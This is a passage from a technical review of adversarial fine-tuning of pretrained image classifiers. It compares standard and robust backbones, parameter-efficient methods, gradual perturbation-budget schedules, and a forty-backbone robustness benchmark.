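| FullLoRA | 20.80% | 5.73% |
| Selected 5% of weights | Not tested | 14.34% |

Wang, Ding and Wang blame the low rank of the added matrices for the collapse of both methods, but Yuan and colleagues also used a rank of 32, and neither method collapsed in their earlier experiments. The learning rate is a plausible reason. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 for full fine-tuning and 5 for LoRA and FullLoRA, while Wang, Ding and Wang give a single rate of 0.04. Yuan and colleagues also enlarged the images to 224 pixels a side, instead of 64. LoRA's failures on Caltech256 could also depend on the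 settings.

The two papers show that parameter-efficient adversarial training can work from a standard backbone, including under AutoAttack. Neither includes a robust backbone, so they don't show how much robust pretraining would add to these methods.

### When full fine-tuning falls behind

With a robust backbone, full fine-tuning is no longer the best method in three of the four combinations of architecture and dataset that Hua and colleagues tested. It trails all four parameter-efficient methods with ViT-B on CIFAR-10. On Caltech256, it comes last with both architectures, and linear probing has the highest robust accuracy. Full fine-tuning is still best with Swin-B on CIFAR-10, at 59.12%.

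The random head is partly responsible. At the start of training, it causes large, uninformative updates to the backbone, which can damage robust features. Hua and colleagues tried to prevent this by adversarially training the head on the frozen backbone before training the other weights. For full fine-tuning of the robust Swin-B, this raised robust accuracy on Caltech256 from 49.13% to 55.42%, the best result on that dataset. Averaged over five target datasets, full fine-tuning improved from 40.04% to 46.25% and overtook every parameter-efficient method, including those that used the same pretrained head. Full fine-tuning can therefore be a good choice for a robust backbone if the head is well initialized.

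How well linear probing does also depends on the attack and its budget. On Stanford Dogs, whose images come from ImageNet, it had the highest accuracy of the six methods under ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, with 45.45%. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, it fell to fifth with 30.90%, while adapters led with 36.30%. At 4/255, the budget used to pretrain the backbone, linear probing was first again with 73.5%. The frozen features are robust to attacks of the size used in pretraining, but less reliably robust to larger ones. Full fine-tuning with a randomly initialized head was last at both budgets.

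Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a different ranking with a robust ResNet-50 in *TWINS*. They froze its weights and adversarially trained the head, while letting the batch normalization statistics adapt to the new images. Robust accuracy was 36.17% on Caltech-256, compared with 48.37% for full fine-tuning, and 12.46% on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.24%. This was not a strict linear probe, because changing the normalization statistics also changes the features, and the backbone may have lost some robustness that way. In any case, the advantage of methods that train few weights in the transformer experiments does not necessarily carry over to convolutional networks.

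### Ablations with the whole backbone trainable

Liu and colleagues also compared all three starting points, which Hua and colleagues did not. They used plain adversarial training of every weight in a ResNet-50, and tested with ten-step PGD at 8/255. CUB200 contains about 6,000 training photographs of 200 bird species:

| Target | Random weights | Standard backbone | Robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
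| Caltech-256 | 31.78% | 39.86% | 48.37% |
| CUB200 | 3.73% | 19.68% | 26.60% |
| Stanford Dogs | 3.59% | 13.32% | 19.80% |

Robust pretraining gains 16 to 23 points over training from scratch, and standard pretraining alone provides 50% to 70% of that gain. The gain over standard pretraining is 6.5 to 8.5 points. These differences are larger than those in the self-supervised experiments on CIFAR-10, and the controls are good. Liu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight penalty in the same way for the random and standard starts, and trained the random start for 120 epochs instead of 60. They also show in a chart that the standard backbone is well behind the robust one under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256.

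They call robust pretraining "indispensable" to robustness on the target task, but their own results show that standard pretraining is far better than none.

A finer comparison comes from Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, who varied the perturbation budget used in pretraining. A budget of 0 gives a standard backbone. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 in three ways, all of which train the whole backbone:

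- The plain method uses a TRADES-style loss.
- TWINS sends half of each batch through a copy of the network that shares all the weights but keeps the normalization statistics from pretraining.
- AutoLoRa sends the loss on unperturbed images through a temporary LoRA branch, so that only the adversarial loss updates the backbone directly. It also sets the learning rate automatically.

The targets were CIFAR-100 and DTD, a set of texture photographs with only 2,760 training images. The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 for each pretraining budget:

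| Target | Method | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 13.33% | 26.33% | 28.28% | 30.08% | 31.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | TWINS | 26.24% | 27.67% | 28.33% | 30.37% | 31.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoLoRa | 27.21% | 29.97% | 31.60% | 32.71% | 33.31% |
| DTD | Plain | 7.23% | 23.62% | 25.32% | 23.49% | 25.48% |
| DTD | TWINS | 8.72% | 20.32% | 24.15% | 24.87% | 25.16% |
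| DTD | AutoLoRa | 9.63% | 24.41% | 26.38% | 27.34% | 27.63% |

On CIFAR-100, most of the standard backbone's disadvantage under plain fine-tuning comes from the fine-tuning procedure. It trails a backbone pretrained at 4/255 by 16.8 points with plain fine-tuning, but by only 4.1 with TWINS and 5.5 with AutoLoRa. With plain fine-tuning, the standard backbone also reached a clean accuracy of only 30.62%, against 57.16% with TWINS, so it had failed to learn the task properly. This may be because Xu and colleagues took the settings for plain fine-tuning from the TWINS paper, where Liu and colleagues had chosen them for robust backbones.

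On DTD, the better procedures do not help the standard backbone in the same way, and it is 16 to 18 points behind with all three methods. CIFAR-100 has about 18 times as many training images, which gives full fine-tuning more opportunity to correct non-robust features. This could also explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and Caltech256 in Hua and colleagues' results, although those datasets also differ in image size and number of classes.

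Adversarial pretraining with a very small perturbation budget gave most of the benefit on DTD. A budget of 1/255, a single brightness level, raised robust accuracy by 12 to 16 points. Increasing it to 8/255 added only another 2 to 5 points, even though the attack at test time was also 8/255.

### How far "necessity" holds

Hua and colleagues write in their abstract of the "necessity" of a robust backbone. The word is justified for linear probing, where a standard backbone never exceeded 2% robust accuracy. Linear probing trains only the head, so it cannot change the features beneath it.

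For the four parameter-efficient methods, the evidence that robust pretraining is necessary is strong on Caltech256 under the settings tested. On CIFAR-10, that claim is too strong for LoRA, which reached 47.7% from both standard backbones. Results from Yuan and colleagues and from Wang, Ding and Wang weaken the claim further, because they started from standard backbones, trained a few percent of the weights, and came close to the results of full fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, the advantage of robust pretraining ranges from about one point for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 to 14 points for Swin-B on Caltech256.

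Within each comparison, Hua and colleagues used two backbones with the same architecture, both pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and ran adversarial training with the same attack and number of epochs. However, the backbones came from different public sources, so their pretraining recipes may have differed in more than the use of adversarial examples.

It is unclear whether Hua and colleagues tuned the standard backbones separately. They describe a grid search over learning rates and weight penalties, but their list of the best settings has no separate entries for standard backbones. If they reused settings chosen for the robust backbones, the standard ones were at a disadvantage, and the collapsed LoRA runs would be less surprising. They also appear to have kept the perturbation budget at 8/255 throughout training, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues later prevented some standard backbones from failing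 by increasing it gradually.

A smaller concern is that Hua and colleagues tested the standard backbones only with ten-step PGD and used AutoAttack only on the robust ones. A stricter attack is unlikely to reverse gaps of 20 points or more, but it could change the order when the two types of backbone are only a point apart. Results from a later benchmark of forty backbones also partly conflict with theirs.

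## Why adversarial fine-tuning of a standard backbone can fail

Some of the standard backbones in the last set of experiments barely learned the target task. Such a failure is poor evidence about the backbone if another training procedure would have avoided it. In an ICLR 2026 paper, Ngnawé and colleagues studied such failures under full fine-tuning and found that many disappear when the perturbation budget rises gradually during training.

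The experiments used six standard backbones. Four were pretrained on labeled ImageNet photographs (ViT-B, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50), and two were CLIP versions of ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B. The target tasks were five small datasets: Caltech256, CUB200, Stanford Dogs, Stanford Cars (196 car models) and FGVC-Aircraft (100 aircraft variants). Adversarial training updated every weight for 50 epochs, using seven APGD steps and a perturbation budget of 4/255 or 8/255. Robust accuracy was measured with a ten-step APGD attack.

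### How training breaks down

With the perturbation budget fixed from the first epoch, Swin-B on Aircraft at 4/255 ended with 7.7% clean accuracy and 4.8% robust accuracy. At 8/255, ConvNeXt-B reached 1.6% clean accuracy on the same task, where random guessing would give 1%. Ngnawé and colleagues call any large loss of clean accuracy relative to ordinary fine-tuning "suboptimal transfer" and use "failure" only for extreme cases like these two.

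Milder losses are common. In tests of ViT-B and Swin-B at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 9/255, adversarial fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy by up to 14% at 1/255 and by at least 10% at 4/255. The target task mattered more than the backbone. Losses were smallest on Caltech256, which has a wide variety of objects, and largest on Aircraft, whose classes look very similar. The backbone still affected the order, since Stanford Dogs was harder than CUB200 for Swin-B but easier for ViT-B. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, Swin-B reached 85.1% robust accuracy at a fixed budget of 4/255 with no special treatment.

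The experiments show that a standard backbone can do much worse than its clean performance suggests. They include no runs from random weights, so we can't tell from them whether a failing backbone is a worse starting point than no pretraining.

### Delayed learning

Validation accuracy rises from the first epoch in ordinary fine-tuning, but it can stay near zero for many epochs in adversarial fine-tuning. Ngnawé and colleagues measured this delay as the epoch at which clean validation accuracy first exceeds 5%. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy passed that threshold around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Larger budgets lengthened the delay, and some runs never passed the threshold.

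Longer delays come with larger accuracy losses, with a correlation above 90%. The proposed explanation is that a late start leaves too few epochs to learn the task. The learning rate makes this worse because it decays along a cosine curve until training ends. Ignoring the short warmup, it is about a third of its peak by epoch 30, so a network that starts learning then also learns slowly.

The correlation between delay and final accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few runs that never reach 5% are enough to make it strong. Such runs have, by construction, the longest possible delay and a very low final accuracy. Extending the fixed-budget runs to 100 or 200 epochs would have tested the explanation directly, but the paper reports no such runs.

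During the delay, the adversarial loss for Swin-B on Cars hardly falls for about 20 epochs at a fixed perturbation size of 4/255, and the loss on unperturbed images stays almost equal to it. This is what we would expect if the network's output barely depended on the image, because perturbing the image would then have little effect on the loss.

### Raising the budget gradually

The remedy, which Ngnawé and colleagues call Epsilon-Scheduling, has three phases:

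1. Until epoch 12, train on unperturbed images.
2. From epoch 12 to epoch 37, attack the training images with a budget that rises linearly from zero to the target.
3. From epoch 37 to epoch 50, train at the full budget.

In symbols, the budget at epoch $t$ is $\varepsilon(t)=\alpha(t)\,\varepsilon_g$, where $\varepsilon_g$ is the target budget and

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

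with $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$. For a target of 8/255, the budget at epoch 22 is therefore 3.2/255. Both settings come from Swin-B on Aircraft. Ordinary fine-tuning there reached 90% of its final validation accuracy at epoch 11, and the average delay at a fixed budget was about 37 epochs. All the other backbones and tasks used the same two values.

With the schedule, Swin-B on Aircraft reached 73.8% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. AutoAttack lowered the robust figure only to 31.4%, so the gain is not an artifact of the weaker test. Averaged over the six backbones, the results were:

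| Target | Clean at 4/255, fixed → scheduled | Robust at 4/255, fixed → scheduled | Robust at 8/255, fixed → scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4% → 69.2% | 3.5% → 29.8% | 1.8% → 20.5% |
| Cars | 25.7% → 82.4% | 14.2% → 45.3% | 2.5% → 28.5% |
| CUB200 | 47.2% → 77.4% | 23.6% → 34.6% | 5.3% → 17.4% |
| Stanford Dogs | 46.0% → 70.8% | 18.8% → 21.5% | 5.7% → 8.6% |
| Caltech256 | 65.4% → 81.0% | 43.0% → 48.9% | 25.7% → 33.6% |

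The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 60 comparisons. Its effect on robust accuracy was more mixed, which the averages don't show. At 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of 30 cases, all on Caltech256, CUB200 or Stanford Dogs. On Stanford Dogs, the schedule lowered the robust accuracy of all four label-pretrained backbones by 2.6 to 5.3 points. On Caltech256, it lowered ResNet-50's by 5.3 points and barely changed that of the other three. Average robust accuracy on these two tasks rose only because the CLIP backbones, which had failed under the fixed budget, improved. CLIP ViT-B on Caltech256, for example, rose from 15.5% to 46.6%.

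The schedule is therefore best understood as a cure for breakdowns. Where fixed-budget training already works, it mostly exchanges some robustness for clean accuracy.

Most of CLIP's apparent weakness on Caltech256 in earlier results came from the training procedure. Hua and colleagues measured 5.29% robust accuracy for a CLIP ViT-B at 8/255. At the same perturbation size, Ngnawé and colleagues obtained a similar 7.3% when they trained with a fixed budget, but 33.7% when they used the schedule.

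### How much the rest of the recipe matters

The fixed-budget runs that failed may have used poor settings, even though the learning rate and weight penalty were tuned only for fixed-budget training and then reused for the scheduled runs. The search lasted 30 minutes per configuration, while a single full run takes between 15 minutes and an hour, and the search method stops weak candidates early. If learning starts only at epoch 25, nearly every candidate looks equally bad when the search selects among them.

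There is some outside evidence for this in the TWINS experiments, where Liu and colleagues had tuned the settings for the standard ResNet-50:

| Standard ResNet-50 at 8/255 | Caltech256 | CUB200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fixed budget | 39.9% | 19.7% | 13.3% |
| Ngnawé and colleagues, fixed budget | 26.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Ngnawé and colleagues, scheduled | 23.0% | 8.7% | 6.9% |

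The two groups used different checkpoints, data splits and test attacks, so the exact gaps between their results are not very informative. Still, on two of these tasks, one group got about twice the robust accuracy with a fixed perturbation budget that the other got with a schedule. A standard ResNet-50 therefore does not always fail at a fixed 8/255, and ordinary tuning is still needed when using a schedule.

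### What the ablations show

To see which part of the schedule matters, Ngnawé and colleagues varied both settings for Swin-B on Cars. These are some of the results, as clean / robust accuracy:

| Attack starts after epoch ($T_1$) | Full budget from epoch ($T_2$) | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed budget) | 60.2% / 31.9% | 6.5% / 3.2% |
| 0 | 30 | 78.4% / 44.7% | 63.3% / 21.8% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% / 40.3% | 75.4% / 19.9% |
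| 5 | 5 | 64.2% / 29.5% | 4.2% / 2.4% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% / 48.6% | 74.8% / 26.0% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% / 1.4% | 1.3% / 1.3% |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0% / 47.3% | 78.1% / 26.6% |
| 12 | 37 (default) | 84.7% / 43.2% | 78.0% / 23.5% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8% / 35.8% | 81.1% / 16.6% |
| 25 | 25 | 0.8% / 0.8% | 0.8% / 0.8% |

In the rows with an abrupt switch, training used unperturbed images for 12 epochs and then switched to the full perturbation budget at once. The networks lost nearly everything they had learned and never recovered, even at 4/255, where a fixed budget from the first epoch gives a usable network. The sudden increase in perturbation size was enough to cause this loss in networks that had started learning the task on time, so a late start cannot be the whole cause of failure.

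In the same rows, the network still collapsed even though the new head was no longer random after 12 epochs. This suggests that the unperturbed phase does more than train the head before the attacks begin.

Raising the perturbation budget gradually helps even without an unperturbed phase (see the rows with $T_1=0$). Reaching the full budget at epoch 25 or 30 instead of the default 37 slightly lowers clean accuracy but raises robust accuracy by three to five points at 4/255 or 8/255, presumably because the network trains longer at the budget used in testing. These are test-set results for one backbone on one task, so they don't establish better defaults.

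Drawing a random perturbation budget between zero and the target for each epoch works less well than raising the budget on a schedule. With a target of 4/255, Swin-B on Aircraft reached 7.9% robust accuracy with random budgets and 32.0% with the schedule. The random budgets averaged half the target, so a low average is not enough if large perturbations can occur early in training. An automatic version of the schedule, which starts raising the budget once validation accuracy levels off and continues to the last epoch, reached 29.4%.

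Accuracy also varies between failing runs. The main results list Swin-B on Cars, trained at a fixed perturbation size of 8/255, with 13.2% clean and 5.6% robust accuracy, about twice the figures in the ablation table. Both results are failures, and with this much variation, small differences between failed networks are not meaningful.

Earlier researchers had already tried raising the perturbation budget linearly when training from random weights. Ngnawé and colleagues cite one study that found little benefit for ResNets and another that found higher clean and robust accuracy for vision transformers. In fine-tuning, the gradual increase helps failing networks of both kinds. It raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy on Cars from 2.9% to 19.3% at 4/255.

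### Expected robustness

Because the schedule often raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, the two methods can be hard to rank. Ngnawé and colleagues propose a measure called expected robustness, the mean accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}(f)=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}(f)\,d\varepsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon(f)$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ under attack at budget $\varepsilon$. In practice, accuracy is measured at every whole brightness level and the points are joined with straight lines. As an invented example, suppose accuracy is 80%, 70%, 60%, 46% and 32% at budgets of 0 to 4 levels. The two end values count half, so the mean is $(40+70+60+46+16)/4=58\%$.

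The schedule raises expected robustness in all 60 comparisons. For ConvNeXt-B on Stanford Dogs at 4/255, it rises from 50.6% to 53.2%, although robust accuracy at the full budget falls from 31.6% to 26.3%.

Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the attacker. The measure treats every budget up to the limit as equally likely, which its designers consider more realistic than assuming every input is attacked at full strength. This is reasonable for a system that mostly receives harmless images and occasional weak perturbations. A deliberate attacker who can use the whole budget has little reason to use less, so robust accuracy remains the relevant figure in that case. The formula allows other weightings, and putting all the weight on $\varepsilon_g$ gives robust accuracy.

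### Scheduled standard backbones against robust ones

Once the breakdowns are out of the way, the comparison between standard and robust backbones becomes more meaningful. Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust versions of the four architectures, but they list these results apart from those for standard backbones. Robust backbones do best at the target budget when it is fixed throughout, so the fair contest is between a scheduled standard backbone and a fixed-budget robust one. At 4/255, robust accuracy was:

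| Target | Architecture | Standard (labels), scheduled | Standard (CLIP), scheduled | Robust, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | ViT-B | 13.2% | 33.9% | 43.3% |
| Aircraft | ConvNeXt-B | 38.0% | 50.7% | 62.0% |
| Cars | ViT-B | 19.1% | 58.6% | 49.3% |
| Cars | ConvNeXt-B | 57.7% | 74.1% | 68.4% |
| Caltech256 | ViT-B | 41.7% | 46.6% | 57.7% |
| Caltech256 | ConvNeXt-B | 61.5% | 52.7% | 67.1% |

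Robust backbones outperform standard backbones pretrained with labels in every row, by 6 to 30 points. With Swin-B on Aircraft, the schedule let the standard backbone learn the task fully, and its clean accuracy of 73.8% almost matched the robust backbone's 74.0%. Its robust accuracy was still 24.5 points lower, at 32.0% compared with 56.5%.

Differences in pretraining data do not explain this gap. Both versions of Swin-B were pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger edition of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and then on the 1,000-class edition. Both versions of ViT-B and ResNet-50 were pretrained on the 1,000-class edition alone. The standard ConvNeXt-B still did worse than the robust one, even though only the standard version was also pretrained on ImageNet-22k. But the pretraining recipes differ in other ways, because the robust backbones come from a separate public collection.

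The exception is CLIP on Cars, where the CLIP ConvNeXt-B beat the robust one by 5.7 points and the CLIP ViT-B beat its robust counterpart by 9.3. The Cars results are all multiples of 0.1%, which suggests 1,000 test images and an uncertainty of about two points in each difference, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. At 8/255, the CLIP backbones also have higher expected robustness on Cars, with 77.1% against at most 70.4% for ConvNeXt-B and 64.5% against at most 52.4% for ViT-B.

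CLIP's captioned pretraining set, LAION-2B, is roughly a thousand times as large as the ImageNet edition used to pretrain the robust ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B. Many online photographs of cars have captions that name the make and model, so the CLIP backbones may have learned much of the task during pretraining. This is a guess, and it does not explain why the same advantage did not appear on Aircraft, where the CLIP backbones trail by 9 to 11 points. They trail by 11 to 14 points on Caltech256.

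The AutoAttack check covered only the label-pretrained Swin-B, so the evidence for CLIP's lead comes only from a ten-step attack with the cross-entropy loss. The result shows that a robust ImageNet backbone is not always the best available start. It does not rule out a benefit from adversarial pretraining on CLIP's own data, because the experiment did not include an adversarially pretrained CLIP backbone.

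Fine-tuning a robust backbone on a schedule that starts with unperturbed images usually makes it less robust. With such a schedule, ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on Aircraft fell from 62.0% to 49.7% at a perturbation size of 4/255, while its clean accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. The initial phase probably erodes the backbone's existing robustness, since Chen and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on unperturbed images removed such robustness entirely.

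### Conflicting gradients

One explanation for the failures is that learning the task and becoming robust pull the weights in different directions. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on unperturbed images and $g_a$ the gradient of the adversarial loss, both with respect to the backbone's weights. A small step of size $\eta$ against $g_a$ changes the clean loss by about

$$-\eta\; g_c\cdot g_a ,$$

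so the clean loss falls if the two gradients point roughly the same way, stays put if they are at right angles, and rises if they oppose each other.

Xu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients during fine-tuning with a TRADES-style loss. It was very low on the DTD texture dataset and the CUB200 bird dataset. The gradients were often nearly perpendicular and sometimes opposed. TWINS had a higher cosine similarity than the plain method and somewhat higher robust accuracy.

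These measurements come from robust backbones, for which fine-tuning works, so conflict between the gradients cannot by itself explain why standard backbones fail. The evidence for conflict in standard backbones is less direct. When Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned Swin-B on unperturbed images from the Cars dataset, the clean loss fell while the adversarial loss rose. They write that this seems to confirm the conflict, but they did not compare the gradients.

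AutoLoRa keeps the clean loss away from the backbone, and it doubled the standard backbone's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. This improvement could come from separating the gradients or from starting gradually, because AutoLoRa also has something close to a schedule. The adversarial terms that reach the backbone have weights of $s$ and $6s$, where $s$ is the current accuracy on unperturbed training images. These weights are 0.05 and 0.3 at 5% accuracy, and 0.8 and 4.8 at 80%, so the backbone is under little adversarial pressure until the network has begun to learn the task. TWINS did nearly as well on CIFAR-100 without separating the gradients or starting gradually, and on DTD the standard backbone still failed with all of these methods.

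### Inherited fragile features

Adversarial fine-tuning may also fail because of what the backbone learned earlier. A network can classify unperturbed images well using patterns that a tiny perturbation can erase or imitate. Li (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning*, calls these patterns "highly predictive, non-robust features" and points out that fine-tuning involves both upstream and downstream data. The fragile features could come from either.

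Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness*, traced the non-robustness of fine-tuned networks to the upstream data. They trained ResNet-18 networks on unperturbed images for seven tasks, starting from either random weights or a standard ImageNet backbone. On one task, an artificial Alphabet dataset of shifted, noisy letters, both networks recognized nearly every letter when not attacked. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.5, evidently half a brightness level, the network trained from random weights kept 99.9% accuracy and the pretrained one 2.9%.

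To find out where the weakness came from, they used universal perturbations, single patterns that push almost any image towards a chosen class. Three results point to the backbone:

- The pattern that fooled the fine-tuned Alphabet network looked like noise, while the one for the network from random weights contained visible parts of the target letter.
- The noise-like pattern already worked at the very start of fine-tuning, before the network could have learned much from the letters.
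- On the other tasks, patterns built against the original ImageNet network also fooled the fine-tuned networks, and had little effect on networks trained from random weights.

This is good evidence of inheritance, but the size of the effect on photographs is doubtful. On Cars, the network trained from random weights scored 53.6% under PGD and the pretrained one 18.6%. Under AutoAttack with the same tiny perturbation budget, they scored 3.5% and 2.5%, so most of the PGD gap on Cars came from PGD failing to find perturbations that exist. AutoAttack still leaves a gap of 18 points on CIFAR-10 and the full gap on Alphabet, while on a dataset of flowers the pretrained network scores higher.

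Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuned networks tended to be more fragile when the target images lay further from ImageNet. They measured how steeply the features change under attack:

$$K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

where $f$ is the backbone and $n$ the number of images. For letters, $K$ was 367.4 with a backbone trained on ImageNet and 32.9 with one trained on the letters themselves. The formula does not correct for the overall size of the features, so the ratio of eleven is only indicative.

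These results do not involve adversarial fine-tuning, which can sometimes overcome inherited fragility. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned the same standard backbone and tested it under attack, apparently at the same small budget. Accuracy under attack rose from 2.9% to 99.8% on Alphabet and from 1.3% to 74.5% on CIFAR-10. Starting from a robust backbone gave higher accuracy under attack on six of the seven tasks. The largest difference was on Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where the robust backbone reached 64.5% and the standard one 31.6%. The standard backbone also reached only 40.3% clean accuracy on Pets, compared with 89.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, which resembles the partial failures in the later experiments.

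### Which explanation fits best

The strongest evidence that fragile features cause the failures comes from experiments that change only the backbone and keep the target training the same. On Aircraft, with the perturbation size fixed at 4/255, a standard Swin-B reached 7.7% clean accuracy and a robust one reached 74.0%. Even the weakest adversarial pretraining that Xu and colleagues tried, at 1/255, raised clean accuracy after plain fine-tuning from 30.6% to 55.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 23.9% to 47.1% on DTD.

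A rough calculation suggests why raising the attack budget gradually can help. Suppose the features of two classes are a distance $D$ apart, and an attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can move an image's features by about $K\varepsilon$. Once $K\varepsilon$ exceeds $D/2$, the attack can move images of both classes to the same point, and the loss then contains almost no information for telling them apart. A standard backbone has a large $K$, so this happens at a small budget. If the budget starts below that level, the network can still learn from attacked images and can lower $K$ before the next increase. An abrupt switch to the full budget leaves no time for this. A robust backbone already has a smaller $K$, so it doesn't need the gradual increase.

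This account fits the ablations, but Ngnawé and colleagues did not track $K$ or $D$ during training. They directly tested the effect of the timing and size of the perturbations. They suppose that early attacks distort useful features, and Hua and colleagues mention distortion of pretrained features as a known risk of full fine-tuning, but neither group measured this distortion in a failing network. Measuring features and gradients in the same run, just before and after an abrupt switch, would help separate the explanations.

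*LORE*, by Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, reports instability early in adversarial fine-tuning for visual encoders more generally, along with lower clean performance. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether a schedule would also help parameter-efficient methods. The LoRA runs that collapsed on Caltech256, and on TinyImageNet in the 2026 experiments of Wang, Ding and Wang, would be natural places to try one.

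## A benchmark of forty backbones

The experiments in earlier sections each compared a handful of backbones. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, compares forty, with training settings tuned separately for each. Its main result seems to contradict Hua and colleagues' claim that a robust backbone is necessary. After 50 epochs of full adversarial fine-tuning, a standard backbone pretrained with labels ranks first, and the best robust backbone ranks ninth.

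### Backbones, losses and protocols

The forty backbones come from 19 architectures with roughly 5 to 90 million weights. Some are convolutional, some are transformers, and some are hybrids that contain both kinds of layer. They fall into six groups by pretraining:

| Pretraining | Backbones | Pretraining images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, one dataset | 20 | ImageNet-1k, 12k or 22k |
| Labels, a larger dataset and then ImageNet-1k | 6 | ImageNet-12k or 22k, then 1k |
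| Adversarial, with labels | 5 | ImageNet-1k |
| Self-supervised, images only | 4 | ImageNet-1k or 22k |
| Self-supervised, images with captions (CLIP) | 3 | LAION-2B or LAION-Aesthetics |
| Mixed: CLIP, then labels | 2 | LAION-2B, then ImageNet |

The number after each ImageNet edition is its approximate number of classes, in thousands.

The researchers trained every backbone with two losses, plain adversarial training and TRADES, for a total of 80 configurations. Both losses used ten APGD steps at a fixed budget of 4/255. TRADES had a $\beta$ of 1, well below the usual 6, so it put comparatively little weight on stability under attack. They didn't tune $\beta$ because plain adversarial training has no equivalent setting.

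Each configuration then went through three protocols: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. The six target datasets were all small, from 1,020 training images for Flowers-102 to 6,922 for Stanford Cars. The others were Aircraft, Caltech101, Oxford Pets and UC Merced Land Use, a set of satellite photographs.

Each configuration had at most 140 minutes of computation for tuning. Large networks train more slowly, so they got fewer trials. In full fine-tuning, tuning could set different learning rates and weight penalties for the backbone and the head.

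The benchmark includes no training from random weights, so it can compare robust backbones with standard ones, but it can't measure how much either gains over that baseline.

### Five test conditions and two scores

The researchers tested each network on unperturbed images, three kinds of adversarial perturbation, and common corruptions such as blur, noise, snow and JPEG compression. The first kind of adversarial perturbation changes each pixel value by at most 4/255, the second has a Euclidean length of at most 2 across the whole image, and the third has absolute changes that sum to at most 75. Training used only the first kind, so the other two and the common corruptions test whether robustness extends to perturbations that the network never trained on.

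The attacks come from AutoAttack, but the test is easier than the standard version. According to the appendix, the program cycles through the available attacks from one test image to the next, so each image has to withstand one attack instead of all four. Most test sets have 1,000 images, and the satellite set has 420.

Six datasets and five conditions give 30 accuracies per configuration, which the paper combines in two ways. The Borda score, borrowed from voting theory, treats each pairing of a dataset and a condition as a voter that ranks the 80 configurations:

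$$B(i)=\sum_{v=1}^{30}\big(m_v-\mathrm{rank}_v(i)\big)$$

Here $m_v$ is the last rank that voter $v$ assigns, which is 80 if no two configurations tie. The highest possible score is therefore $30\times 79=2{,}370$. The winner after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning has 2,281 points, so its average rank is about 4.

The sum score adds the 30 accuracies. The figures below are this sum divided by 30, which is the average accuracy over all datasets and conditions. Two of the five conditions involve no attacker, so neither score measures robust accuracy alone.

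### Rankings under each protocol

These are the leading configurations by Borda score, with the best-placed backbone of the opposite kind:

| Protocol | First place | Average accuracy | Best of the other kind | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 50 epochs | Standard ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-22k, TRADES | 66.0% | 9th: robust ConvNeXt-B, TRADES | 55.4% |
| Full, 5 epochs | Robust ConvNeXt-T, TRADES | 20.2% | 5th: standard DeiT-S, plain | 13.0% |
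| Linear probing, 50 epochs | Robust DeiT-S, plain | 30.4% | 9th: standard EfficientNet-B0, plain | 3.3% |

ConvNeXt-T is a smaller version of the convolutional ConvNeXt-B, DeiT-S is a small vision transformer, and EfficientNet-B0 is a small convolutional network. Robust backbones take the first four places after 5 epochs and the first eight in linear probing. The researchers conclude that robust pretraining is best when fine-tuning is short or trains few weights, and pretraining with labels on a large dataset is best when there is enough computation for full fine-tuning.

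Full fine-tuning for 50 epochs was also far better in absolute terms. In the paper's tables, its best sum score is 19.79, which is 2.6 times the best score after 5 epochs, 7.73. The paper describes the higher score as 61% higher, but 61% is how far the lower score falls below it.

The Borda rankings under the two restricted protocols can be misleading, because some networks near the top had learned almost nothing. Random guessing would average 1.8% across the six datasets. EfficientNet-B0 with TRADES averaged the same 1.8% in linear probing, yet ranked tenth out of 80, one place above a standard Swin-B that averaged 26.7%.

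This can happen because a network that assigns every image to the same class classifies about 1% of images correctly on a dataset with 100 classes, with or without an attack. A network that classifies clean images well but scores 0% under attack scores lower than the first network in three of the five conditions.

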